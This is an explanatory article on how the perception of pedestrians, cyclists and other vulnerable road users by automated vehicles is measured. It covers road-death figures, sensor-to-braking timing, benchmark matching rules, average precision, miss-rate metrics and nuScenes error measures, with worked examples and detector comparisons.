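# Evaluating how automated vehicles perceive pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users

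## Vulnerable road users and how automated cars detect them

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. In a city, that software has to find the people outside cars and estimate, many times a second, where they are, which way they face and how fast they move. Engineers call this part of the system perception.

A vulnerable road user (VRU) is a person in traffic with no vehicle body to protect them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user or e-scooter rider. Official definitions differ slightly, mostly over motorcyclists. The World Health Organization (WHO) includes them in its fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026). The US Federal Highway Administration leaves them out but includes highway workers on foot in a work zone, according to *Vulnerable Road User Detection for Roadside-Assisted Safety Protection* (2025), a survey from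 the University of California, Riverside.

### How many people die

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, and more than half of them were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). That majority depends heavily on including motorcyclists, who make up nearly a third of all deaths. The latest separate worldwide figures for pedestrians and cyclists are from 2021, when crashes killed 274,000 pedestrians (23% of all road deaths) and 71,000 cyclists (6%), according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*.

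The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, including 6,529 pedestrians and 1,148 cyclists (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). Pedestrian deaths fell 8% from the year before and cyclist deaths rose 4%. In the European Union, 19,350 people died on the roads in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). The Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* reports that vulnerable road users, including riders of mopeds, motorcycles and personal mobility devices, accounted for 70% of road deaths in urban areas in 2024.

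Some of the road users of most interest here are hard to identify in the American categories. NHTSA's fact sheet *Pedestrians* (2026) counts only people on foot, sitting or lying down, and excludes anyone in a wheelchair or stroller or on a scooter or skateboard. NHTSA's 2025 estimate for everyone outside a motor vehicle is 8,097, about 420 more than pedestrians and cyclists together, and the remainder presumably includes these excluded groups. Riders of motorized bicycles have counted as cyclists since 2022.

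The circumstances of these deaths matter for any test of perception. In 2024, 84% of US pedestrian deaths happened in urban areas, 76% in the dark, and 73% away from intersections, where maps are little help in predicting that somebody may cross. Cyclist deaths were also mostly urban (81%), but only 52% happened in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026).

### From sensor data to braking

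Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a woman steps out from between two parked cars 40 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would reach her in 2.9 seconds. Braking firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for everything that has to happen before braking begins.

A well-documented example of an automated car's sensors is the set carried by the two Renault Zoe electric cars that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset from the company now called Motional. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes six cameras, five radars and one lidar on each car. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Each camera took 12 pictures a second and the lidar made 20 turns a second, so at 50 km/h the car moves 1.2 metres between pictures and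 0.7 metres between turns.

Cameras are cheap and record shape and colour in detail, but a single camera measures depth poorly, and ordinary cameras do much worse in low light, as Mannion (2019) explains in *Vulnerable road user detection*. This matters because many pedestrians are killed at night. Lidar supplies its own light and gives accurate 3D positions. Radar has a long range and measures speed well, but its spatial resolution is too low to show much of a person's shape. To combine the three, the software must know exactly how the sensors are positioned relative to one another and when each measurement was made. If the alignment drifts, a pedestrian's pixels in the camera image no longer match the same pedestrian's points in the lidar cloud.

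A detector, nowadays a neural network trained on labelled examples, turns this data into a list of objects. For each object, it outputs a class, such as "pedestrian", a 3D box with a position, size and heading, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections from more to less reliable, but it is not necessarily a probability, so a detection with a score of 0.6 may not be correct 60% of the time.

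A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into a track, the record of one object over time. The track gives a steadier estimate of the woman's speed and direction, and lets the tracker keep following her through a frame in which the detector missed her. Tracking also removes some errors, since a reflection that looks like a person in one frame may be gone in the next. However, tracking can add delay. If the tracker waits for three lidar turns before it accepts a new object, the car travels another two metres in that time.

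The forecasting stage extends the track into the future. If the woman is 3 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, she will enter it in 2 seconds and need more than another second to cross it. The planner compares this forecast with the car's intended route and brakes because the car would reach her while she is crossing.

An error early in this chain is hard to correct later. If the detector first reports the woman when she is 20 metres away, the car has less than half a second before it must brake at full force. At 65 km/h, the same stop takes 23 metres and the original 1.9 seconds fall to 0.9. A pedestrian hit by the front of a car is also 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50, according to WHO.

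Some newer systems replace these separate stages with a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path. These systems may not produce a list of bounding boxes to score.

### Why people are harder to detect than cars

Much of the difficulty in detecting people with lidar comes from their small size. The lidar on the nuScenes cars had 32 beams, spaced about 1.3 degrees apart vertically, and at 20 turns a second it took a measurement roughly every third of a degree horizontally. At 40 metres, the points fall about 90 centimetres apart in height and 23 centimetres apart in width. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about four points at that distance, while the back of a car returns about a dozen and its side about thirty. A lidar with more beams raises all these counts, but the ratio between person and car stays much the same. If parked cars hide the person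 up to the waist, perhaps two points remain, which is very little for telling a person from a signpost.

A pedestrian's small footprint also makes position errors more serious. A bounding box that is half a metre out of place still covers most of a car, but it may miss a pedestrian altogether.

Shape also makes people hard to detect because, unlike a rigid car, a person bends, sits, pushes a stroller or carries an umbrella that hides the head and shoulders. *Vulnerable Road User Detection for Roadside-Assisted Safety Protection* covers separate research efforts on umbrellas, wheelchairs, strollers and e-scooters, and describes this work as scattered. One method it reviews tried to separate skateboarders, cyclists and pedestrians in lidar data by speed, but it could confuse skateboarders with cyclists because they travel at similar speeds. E-scooter riders look like pedestrians but move much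 faster. If a detector finds a rider but labels them a pedestrian, a forecast that assumes walking pace will put them in the wrong place.

People also move less predictably than cars. They do not keep to lanes, they can stop or turn within a step, and children run out from places hidden from the car's sensors. Mannion adds that gestures, such as a cyclist's arm signal or a police officer directing traffic, change what the car should do even if the detector draws every bounding box perfectly. A detector that depends on line of sight cannot find someone who is completely hidden. The remedy then is to drive more slowly or use information from another vehicle or a roadside sensor.

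### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers score a detector against ground truth, the labels that people made or checked to show who was in each recorded scene. In the nuScenes dataset, annotators drew a 3D box around each object in two frames per second, and software filled in some of the boxes between those drawn by hand.

Ground-truth labels contain errors and omissions. Fong and colleagues report that the outside labelling company did not document its quality checks, and that their own team found several missing labels when it replayed the scenes as video. A detector that correctly reports an unlabelled person is scored as raising a false alarm. The team also discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that no detector is penalised for missing a person whom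 both sensors failed to register. Cameras face the reverse problem, because some labelled objects appear in the lidar data but not in any image.

Once the labels are fixed, evaluators score a detector by counting its true positives, false negatives and false positives. A true positive is a report that matches a labelled object, though benchmarks set different requirements for how close the match must be. A false negative is a labelled object that the detector missed, and a false positive is a report of an object that is not there. According to Mannion, typical sources of false positives are reflections, clothes on display in shop windows, and large advertisements with people in them.

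In a set of recordings with 100 labelled people, a detector might find 90 of them and make 30 false reports. Its recall, the share of labelled people it found, would be 90%, and its miss rate would be 10%. Its precision, the share of its reports that match a labelled person, would be 90 out of 120, or 75%.

Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a report. With invented but typical numbers, the same detector might behave like this:

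| Confidence threshold | People found | People missed | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 93% |

A detector with a low confidence threshold finds nearly everybody but also produces many false detections. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but causes the detector to miss more people. Benchmarks usually combine results across all thresholds into one number, average precision, but a car on the road has to use a particular threshold. Two detectors with the same average precision can perform differently at that threshold.

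Recall per frame also doesn't measure how likely a detector is to miss a person entirely. Misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, because whatever hid a person in one frame, such as darkness, a parked car or an unusual posture, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. A detector with a 10% miss rate is therefore more likely to miss someone five times running than the 1 in 100,000 chance it would have if frames were independent. At the same 90% recall, the ten misses in the example could be ten people who each went undetected for a moment, which a tracker can bridge, or one person whom the detector never found.

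### Driver assistance and driverless operation

When a vehicle fails to detect a person, the danger depends on whether a human is also watching the road. With driver assistance, a human drives or supervises at all times. Examples include automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, and systems that steer and keep a following distance while the driver stays responsible. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Robotaxis operate this way, within areas and conditions that their operators choose. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, with supervised systems at Level 2 and below and driverless ones at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request.

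The right detection threshold depends partly on whether a person is driving. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), a false alarm can cause hard braking in front of the car behind, and an attentive driver can, at least in principle, still react to a pedestrian the system misses. Both are reasons to set a fairly high threshold. A driverless car has no driver to catch its misses, so it needs high recall while still avoiding false alarms, such as stopping for people pictured on posters.

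The equipment also tends to differ. Robotaxi companies map their streets in advance and commonly use lidar. In 2019 Mannion considered lidar too expensive for widespread use in consumer cars, and although several makers have since fitted it, many driver-assistance systems still rely on cameras and radar. Results from one kind of system may therefore not apply to the other. This matters in practice because track tests mostly cover the emergency braking of consumer cars, while the best crash statistics come from driverless fleets.

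Benchmarks test detectors on recorded scenes. They can cover many thousands of labelled people at low cost and show which ones a detector misses, but they don't test whether the car brakes, and they are only as representative as their recordings. Danger-weighted analysis uses the same recordings but gives more weight to a missed person in the car's path than to one far down a side street. Track tests check whether the complete car stops for a dummy, but only in a small number of scripted situations. Crash investigations can establish in detail why one system failed in one crash, but not how often such failures happen.

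Fleet crash rates measure the outcome people care about, but deaths are rare. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 imply about one pedestrian death for every 510 million miles driven in the United States, and one cyclist death for every 2.9 billion. A fleet must drive a very long way before researchers can compare its death rates with these, so they mostly compare injuries and less serious crashes.

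## How benchmarks count people as found or missed

Every benchmark needs a rule for how closely a detection must match a labelled person to count as a hit, because no detector draws a box exactly where the annotator did. If a detection isn't close enough, the person counts as missed and the detection counts as a false alarm. The rules differ between benchmarks, and they affect pedestrians and cyclists more than cars.

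### Overlap between boxes

The most common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the space the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total space they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Seen from above, a pedestrian's box might measure 0.6 by 0.6 metres. Suppose a detector gets the box's size, height and heading right but puts it 0.3 metres to one side. The predicted and true boxes overlap by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 square metres and together cover 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.54 square metres, so the IoU is 0.33. If the detector shifts a 4.5-metre car's box lengthwise by the same 0.3 metres, the boxes overlap along 4.2 of the 4.8 metres they cover together, and the IoU is 0.88.

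Two widely used datasets, KITTI (recorded in Karlsruhe and published in 2012) and the Waymo Open Dataset (from the American robotaxi company), require an IoU of 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists and 0.7 for vehicles (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Pillar with Fine-grained Feature for 3D Object Detection*). Under these thresholds, the car in the example counts as found and the pedestrian counts as missed. The largest position error that still passes is 20 centimetres for the pedestrian and 79 centimetres lengthwise for the car, so the lower threshold for people makes up for only part of the difference in size. Errors in size can also cause a miss. A perfectly centred box 0.85 metres square around the same pedestrian has an IoU just below 0.5.

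Camera benchmarks apply the same formula to flat boxes in the image. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of street images from 31 European cities, sets the threshold at 0.5 because people's bodies change shape so much. A flat box has no depth, so a hit shows that the detector found the person in the image, but not that it estimated the person's distance correctly.

Some networks label individual pixels as "person" and draw no boxes. *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard evaluations of these networks do not consistently specify how much of a person the network must cover. A single patch of pixels may also span two pedestrians standing close together, which lowers the ordinary IoU for each of them. The paper's adjusted measure removes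 that penalty, and in its illustration the IoU for one of the two pedestrians rises from 0.50 to 0.99.

Benchmarks also have to handle multiple detections of the same person. In EuroCity Persons, the detection with the highest confidence counts as the hit and the others count as false positives. Waymo's procedure instead pairs detections with people so that the total overlap is as large as possible (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*).

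### Distance between centres

nuScenes ignores overlap when it decides what counts as a hit. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, measure the distance on the ground between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes, and they repeat the scoring with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They give two reasons. The rule separates finding an object from judging its size and heading, and it avoids giving an IoU of zero to a pedestrian or bicycle whose box is only slightly out of place. The pedestrian 0.3 metres out of place, who failed under IoU, passes at all four limits.

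Matching detections by centre distance instead of overlap changed the results. When Caesar and colleagues applied KITTI's overlap thresholds to camera-based detectors, the scores for pedestrians and bicycles fell to zero, which made it impossible to rank the detectors on those classes. With a centre-distance limit of 2 metres, MonoDIS was the clear winner among the camera detectors. For bicycles, it also moved ahead of both lidar detectors in the comparison. Caesar and colleagues find this plausible because a bicycle's thin frame returns few lidar points.

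The wider limits are lenient, however. Four metres is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, so a detector can report a person on the pavement as standing in the road and still score a hit at that limit. Averaging over the four limits reduces the credit for such errors but doesn't remove it. A detector that placed every pedestrian 1.5 metres from their true position, with no other errors, would score 0% at 0.5 and 1 metre and 100% at 2 and 4 metres, for an average of 50%.

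### A depth tolerance for cameras

A camera-based detector usually gets a person's direction right but misjudges the distance. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a rule for the Waymo data that tolerates errors in distance only. If a box is too near or too far by less than a set share of the true distance, the evaluator slides it along the line of sight until it is as close as possible to the labelled centre, and then calculates the IoU. With a tolerance of 10%, a box for an object 50 metres away may be up to 5 metres too near or too far. The experiments also used a lower IoU threshold of 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists.

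BEVFormer, the detector that won Waymo's camera-only contest in 2022, had an average precision (explained below) of 22.3% on pedestrians under the ordinary rule and 71.1% with the 10% tolerance. PointPillars, an established lidar detector, rose only from 58.3% to 62.7% because its distances were already accurate, so BEVFormer overtook it. *LET-3D-AP* also includes a stricter version that reduces credit in proportion to the distance error, and PointPillars led again under that version, 61.0% to 53.2%. SWFormer, a stronger lidar detector, stayed ahead of both under every rule.

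How much position error a benchmark should tolerate depends on how the car uses the detection. For a person 40 metres ahead, a 10% error in distance is 4 metres, or about 0.3 seconds of travel at 50 km/h. That would take up part of the 1.9 seconds the car had to spare in the earlier example, but the tolerated error shrinks as the car gets closer. A sideways error of 4 metres, which the widest nuScenes limit allows, could put the person in the wrong lane.

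### Average precision

Once the matching rule has sorted reports into hits and false alarms, most 3D benchmarks summarise them as average precision (AP). Suppose that annotators labelled five people in a set of ten images, and that a detector made seven reports. Ranked by confidence, they might look like this:

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
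| 1 | 0.95 | Hit | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.90 | Hit | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.80 | False alarm | 40% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.70 | Hit | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.55 | False alarm | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.40 | Hit | 80% | 67% |
| 7 | 0.30 | False alarm | 80% | 57% |

Each row gives the recall and precision of a system that accepts only the reports down to that row. For each level of recall, the evaluator takes the best precision at that recall or higher. Here that is 100% up to a recall of 40%, 75% up to a recall of 60%, and 67% up to a recall of 80%. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector never found the fifth person. AP is the area under this stepped curve: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.68, or 68%.

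Benchmarks calculate the area in different ways. Braun and colleagues average the precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0% to 100%, which gives 71% for this list. KITTI now uses 40 levels, which gives 68%. nuScenes removes the parts of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%, because results there are noisy, and rescales what remains. This gives about 63% on the same stepped curve. A detector that never reaches 10% on both measures at once scores zero for the class.

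Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and, in nuScenes, also over the four distance limits. Pedestrians are one of ten nuScenes classes, with the same weight as traffic cones or trailers. If a new detector raises pedestrian AP by 10 points and changes nothing else, mAP rises by one point. The overall nuScenes detection score (NDS), which gives mAP half the weight, rises by half a point. Waymo's ranking averages only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so pedestrians and cyclists make up two thirds of the score.

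### Log-average miss rate

Camera benchmarks for pedestrians mostly use the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. It is calculated from a curve that plots the share of people missed against the number of false positives per image. Evaluators read the miss rate at nine points from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image, each about 1.8 times the one before. At each point, they use the lowest confidence threshold that keeps false positives at or below that rate.

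The seven reports in the table came from ten images, so one false alarm equals 0.1 per image. The four strictest points allow no false alarms, so the detector must stop after its second report and misses 60% of the people. The points at 0.1 and 0.18 allow one false alarm, which lowers the miss rate to 40%. The last three points allow all three false alarms, and the miss rate falls to 20%. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of these nine values, or the ninth root of their product, which is 38%. An ordinary average would give 42%.

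The geometric mean is lower because it depends on ratios. Cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% at one point improves the score as much as cutting it from 60% to 30% at another. A detector can therefore gain a lot from small reductions in miss rate at the lenient end of the range, where it already finds nearly everyone and raises the most false alarms.

### Recall at the threshold a car would use

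Neither score gives recall at the confidence threshold set in the car. For example, one detector might find 60% of pedestrians with no false alarms but miss the rest at every threshold. Another might find every pedestrian, but with four in ten of its reports false at every threshold. Both have an AP of 60%. If the car's designers require nine in ten reports to be correct, the first detector finds 60% of pedestrians and the second has no usable threshold. If they accept four false reports in ten, the second finds every pedestrian.

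The log-average miss rate at least covers only a fixed range of false positives, but that range is generous for a moving car. A camera that takes 12 pictures a second, like those on the nuScenes cars, would produce one false report about every eight seconds at the strictest of the nine points and 12 every second at the most lenient. Tracking would remove some of these, but Braun and colleagues write that driver assistance can accept a detection rate of about 90% only if false alarms are essentially zero. Even the strictest point appears to allow more false alarms than that.

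### People left out of scoring

All these scores depend on which labelled people the benchmark includes. Waymo ignores boxes without lidar points, a rule similar to the nuScenes one described earlier. Hays, Ramanan and Kong (2022) found that almost half of the objects more than 50 metres away contained no lidar points, so such rules remove many distant objects.

Waymo sorts the remaining objects into two levels of difficulty. Its *3D Detection* assigns an object to LEVEL_2 if it has one to five lidar points or if the dataset marks it as hard, and to LEVEL_1 otherwise. Results for LEVEL_2 also include the LEVEL_1 objects, and Waymo's official ranking uses this wider set. In 2019 the first baseline detector scored an AP of 62.1% on LEVEL_1 pedestrians and 55.9% on LEVEL_2. Beyond 50 metres it scored 47.0% and 37.9%. Because the LEVEL_2 scores include the easier pedestrians, the detector must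 have scored even lower on the hard ones alone. KITTI sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their size, how much of them is hidden behind something else, and how much the edge of the image cuts off.

Benchmarks also set distance limits. nuScenes scores nothing beyond 50 metres, and Waymo's lidar labels stop at 75 metres. Argoverse 2 scores objects out to 150 metres, according to Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*. Hays and colleagues worry about the shorter limits mainly because of motorways. The limits matter less in a city, because a car at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres.

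Benchmarks also exclude some people because of their category. nuScenes labels strollers, people in wheelchairs, and riders of small personal vehicles such as e-scooters, but its detection benchmark leaves all of them out because it removes classes with fewer than 10,000 labels. A detector that correctly finds a wheelchair user and reports a pedestrian may lose points, because the scored labels don't include that person.

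EuroCity Persons treats its exclusions more neutrally, marking "ignore regions" where detections neither raise nor lower the score. These regions cover people less than 20 pixels tall, groups too dense to separate, and anyone behind glass, sitting or lying down. Detecting or missing a person who has fallen in the road would therefore not affect the score.

Researchers usually compare camera-based detectors on the "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, which leaves out people who are too small in the image or too hidden. This exclusion has influenced camera research more than any other. The 2009 Caltech pedestrian benchmark limited the subset to people more than 50 pixels tall with most of their body in view. CityPersons, which adds pedestrian boxes to the Cityscapes street images, requires at least 50 pixels and 65% visibility. EuroCity Persons requires more than 40 pixels, with less than 40%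 of the person hidden or cut off.

Results outside this subset are much worse. On EuroCity Persons, a 2019 detector trained on people of all sizes had a log-average miss rate of 8.1% on the reasonable subset and 33.9% on people who were 40% to 80% hidden. On CityPersons, the best published detector in a 2022 comparison had rates of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on people less than 65% visible. A pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars is in the harder group until most of her body is visible.

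### Why benchmarks exclude people

One good reason is that labels become unreliable when people appear very small. Braun and colleagues asked annotators to place each side of a box within two pixels of the true edge. If the label for a person 200 pixels tall and 80 wide is shifted two pixels across and two up, a perfect detection still has an IoU of 0.93 with it. For a person 20 pixels tall and 8 wide, the same shift reduces the IoU to 0.51, barely above the threshold. At that size, a benchmark would largely measure annotators' errors. Boxes drawn around one or two lidar points are similarly unreliable.

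Exclusions also make comparisons fairer. Counting people whom only a camera could see would be unfair to lidar-only detectors, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that nuScenes can be unfair to camera-only ones. Scores for rare classes can also be unstable. With few labelled wheelchair users, a handful of hits or misses could change the AP for that class by many points, and mAP would give it the same weight as the AP for cars.

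These are sound reasons for leaving people out of a ranking of detectors, but weaker ones for leaving them out of a safety case, because a car can still hit someone whose label was too uncertain to score. EuroCity Persons partly addresses this by reporting results for small and heavily hidden people as separate groups.

### Scoring the pedestrians closest to the car

The reasonable subset can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car, as *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) shows with an example from CityPersons. The subset selects people only by the height of their box and the share of it that is visible. Someone crossing in a group a few metres ahead may fail the 65% visibility requirement because a companion hides part of her body. The height requirement probably does less harm, because by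 Feifel and colleagues' geometry an adult shrinks to 50 pixels only at roughly 80 metres.

The method replaces the subset with five categories, using the Cityscapes labels that assign each pixel to an object. Three categories are for people hidden by things such as cars and signs, by other pedestrians, or by both. The other two are for clearly visible people, who count as foreground if they are at least 190 pixels tall and as background otherwise. A 1.7-metre adult is 190 pixels tall at 22 metres, the distance the method allows for emergency braking from 30 km/h on a slippery road.

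Feifel and colleagues also divide false positives into three kinds. In a scale error, the box has roughly the right centre but the wrong size. In a localisation error, the box overlaps a real person too little to count as a match. Any other false positive is a "ghost detection", with no pedestrian nearby. They argue that ghost detections disrupt driving most, because a car that brakes for a badly drawn box is still reacting to a real person. Their filtered log-average miss rate applies the usual calculation to one category of people at a time, and a second version counts only ghost detections as false positives.

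To test the measures, they trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs of the kind in use around 2022. The table shows the average for each design, in per cent, with lower numbers better:

| Network design | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
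| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The background results are close to those for the reasonable subset and put the designs in the same order. Feifel and colleagues conclude that distant pedestrians dominate the standard score. The validation images contain 1,269 people in the background and 348 in the foreground. The order changes in the foreground. FPN-ResNet-50, the worst design on the standard measure, comes second, and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last when only ghosts count as false positives.

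However, the case against the standard score is weaker than it may look. The same design came first in every column, so someone choosing by that score would still have picked it. Many of the foreground differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. For ghosts, the 95% confidence intervals for the best and second-best designs overlap, at 1.2 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.5.

Results at a specific threshold are more informative. For each detector, Feifel and colleagues found the highest confidence threshold at which it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians, and counted the ghosts at that threshold. Of the 44 detectors, 37 found all 348 pedestrians and the other seven missed one each. But the number of ghosts varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design, and had no visible relation to the log-average miss rate. The detector with the fewest ghosts, 0.48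 per image, used the FPN-ResNet-50 design, which had the worst average on the standard benchmark. At 12 images a second, even that detector would produce nearly six ghosts a second before any tracking.

A detector that finds all 348 people may still miss others. If the 348 were independent cases, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 0.9%. Choosing the threshold on the same images also makes the detector look better than it would on new ones.

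The foreground category also has gaps. It uses height in pixels to measure closeness, so a child 1.1 metres tall does not enter it until about 14 metres from the car. At 50 km/h on the same slippery road, the braking formula gives 45 metres instead of 22, which would move many people from the background to the foreground. The foreground also includes only clearly visible people, so a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car 10 metres ahead belongs to one of the hidden categories, for which the study reports no miss rates.

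## How errors in position, size, orientation and velocity are measured

A detector can find a pedestrian and still get her position, size, heading or speed wrong. nuScenes measures these mistakes with five average errors, which Caesar and colleagues defined together with the centre-distance rule. The evaluator calculates these errors only for detections whose centre lies within 2 metres of a labelled object of the same class.

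### The five errors

Average translation error (ATE) is the distance in metres between the predicted and labelled centres on the ground. If a detector places a woman 0.3 metres too far left and 0.4 metres too far away, the error is 0.5 metres. ATE excludes predictions outside the 2-metre limit, so no single error can exceed 2 metres.

ATE measures the size of a position error but not its direction. Misjudging a pedestrian's distance by 0.7 metres changes the estimated time a car at 50 km/h takes to reach her by only 0.05 seconds, but the same error sideways could place her in the car's lane when she is standing on the kerb. For cameras, *LET-3D-AP* assumes that errors in distance grow with range while sideways errors stay about the same in metres.

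Average scale error (ASE) measures how much the predicted box differs in size from the labelled one. The evaluator moves and turns the predicted box until its centre and heading match the label, calculates the three-dimensional IoU, and subtracts it from 1. Suppose a person's true box is 0.6 metres wide and long and 1.70 metres tall, and the detector reports 0.7, 0.7 and 1.75 metres. The true box, at 0.612 cubic metres, fits inside the predicted box, at 0.858 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.71 and the scale error is 0.29. Adding the same few centimetres to the box of an average car gives an error of only 0.10.

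A detector can reach a size error of about 0.3 for this person without measuring her, by giving every pedestrian the same average box. The average pedestrian box in the nuScenes training data is 0.73 by 0.67 by 1.77 metres (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*). Using that box would again give an error of 0.29 for the adult in the example, but 0.74 for a child 1.1 metres tall and 0.45 metres wide. nuScenes puts adults and children in one pedestrian class, so the average error hides this difference.

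Average orientation error (AOE) is the smallest angle between the predicted and labelled headings, in radians. One radian is about 57°. A box facing exactly backwards has an error of 3.14 (180°), and random headings would give an average error of 1.57 (90°).

Average velocity error (AVE) measures the length of the vector difference between the detected and true velocities along the ground, in metres per second, so it covers both speed and direction. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes walk at 1.3 m/s on average. If a detector classes such a pedestrian as stationary, the error is 1.3 m/s, and if it gets the speed right but the direction backwards, the error is 2.6 m/s. MonoDIS, the best camera detector in the 2019 nuScenes contest, had an average error of 0.89 m/s on pedestrians. A forecast based on a velocity that far off would be wrong by 1.8 metres after 2 seconds, during which a pedestrian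 walking at the average speed would cover 2.6 metres.

The fifth measure, average attribute error (AAE), is the share of detected objects that get the wrong attribute, such as "sitting" for a person who is standing.

### Averaging over the people found

nuScenes doesn't take a plain average of the errors. The evaluator goes down the list of detections from the most to the least confident and, at each level of recall, calculates the mean error of everyone found so far. It then averages these running means over the recall levels from 10% up to the highest the detector reached.

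In the earlier example, the detector found four of the five labelled people. If their position errors, from most to least confident detection, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 metres, the plain average would be 0.35 metres. The running means would be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 metres, which average 0.20. The 0.8-metre error enters only the last running mean, so the published figure mostly reflects errors for the people the detector was most confident about.

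The fifth person, whom the detector missed, has no position error and doesn't affect the result, so a poor detector can look precise. In 2019 the lidar detector PointPillars had an AP of 1.1% on bicycles, many of which were probably parked away from the road, and an ATE of 0.31 metres. MonoDIS had an AP of 24.5% and an ATE of 0.71 metres. On position error alone, PointPillars would seem the better bicycle detector. The only safeguard is that a detector which never reaches 10% recall on a class receives an error of 1 on every measure for that class.

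Deniz and Koçyiğit tested this effect directly. Their detector finds objects in camera images from typed class names and measures them with lidar, without training on labelled 3D boxes. When they raised its confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.40, it reported fewer objects and mAP fell from 29.8% to 26.7%. The average position error improved from 0.634 to 0.620 metres, and the velocity error from 0.733 to 0.683 m/s. These averages improved because they no longer included some of the worse boxes, while the remaining boxes were no more accurate than before.

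### Errors by type of road user

Most recent papers publish only averages over all classes, which give little information about pedestrians. *nuCarla* (2025), which introduces a simulated dataset in the nuScenes format, does list errors by class. It reports them for BEVFormer, the camera detector that won Waymo's 2022 contest, on the real nuScenes validation scenes. The table shows these errors beside the 2019 results that Caesar and colleagues published for PointPillars and MonoDIS, with heading errors converted to degrees.

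| Road user | Detector | AP (%) | ATE (m) | ASE | AOE | AVE (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | PointPillars (lidar) | 59.7 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 21° | 0.25 |
| | MonoDIS (camera) | 37.0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 73° | 0.89 |
| | BEVFormer (camera) | 49.4 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 25° | 0.36 |
| Bicycle | PointPillars | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 31° | 0.43 |
| | MonoDIS | 24.5 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 60° | 0.93 |
| | BEVFormer | 39.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 28° | 0.25 |
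| Motorcycle | PointPillars | 27.4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 45° | 0.63 |
| | MonoDIS | 29.0 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 29° | 3.15 |
| | BEVFormer | 42.9 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 25° | 0.53 |
| Car | PointPillars | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 11° | 0.24 |
| | MonoDIS | 47.8 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 4° | 1.78 |
| | BEVFormer | 61.8 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 4° | 0.33 |

The 2019 results come from the nuScenes test scenes, but this probably matters little, because *nuCarla* reports that detectors perform about equally well on the two sets.

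Between MonoDIS and BEVFormer, camera detection of pedestrians improved most in heading and velocity. MonoDIS's average heading error was 73°, close to what guessing would produce. Position error fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.64 metres, and the 2019 lidar detector is still more than twice as accurate. This comparison is a little unfair to BEVFormer, because it found more pedestrians than MonoDIS and the extra ones were presumably harder to measure. The scale error for pedestrians is about 0.3 for all three detectors, roughly the same as for the average-sized box in the example above.

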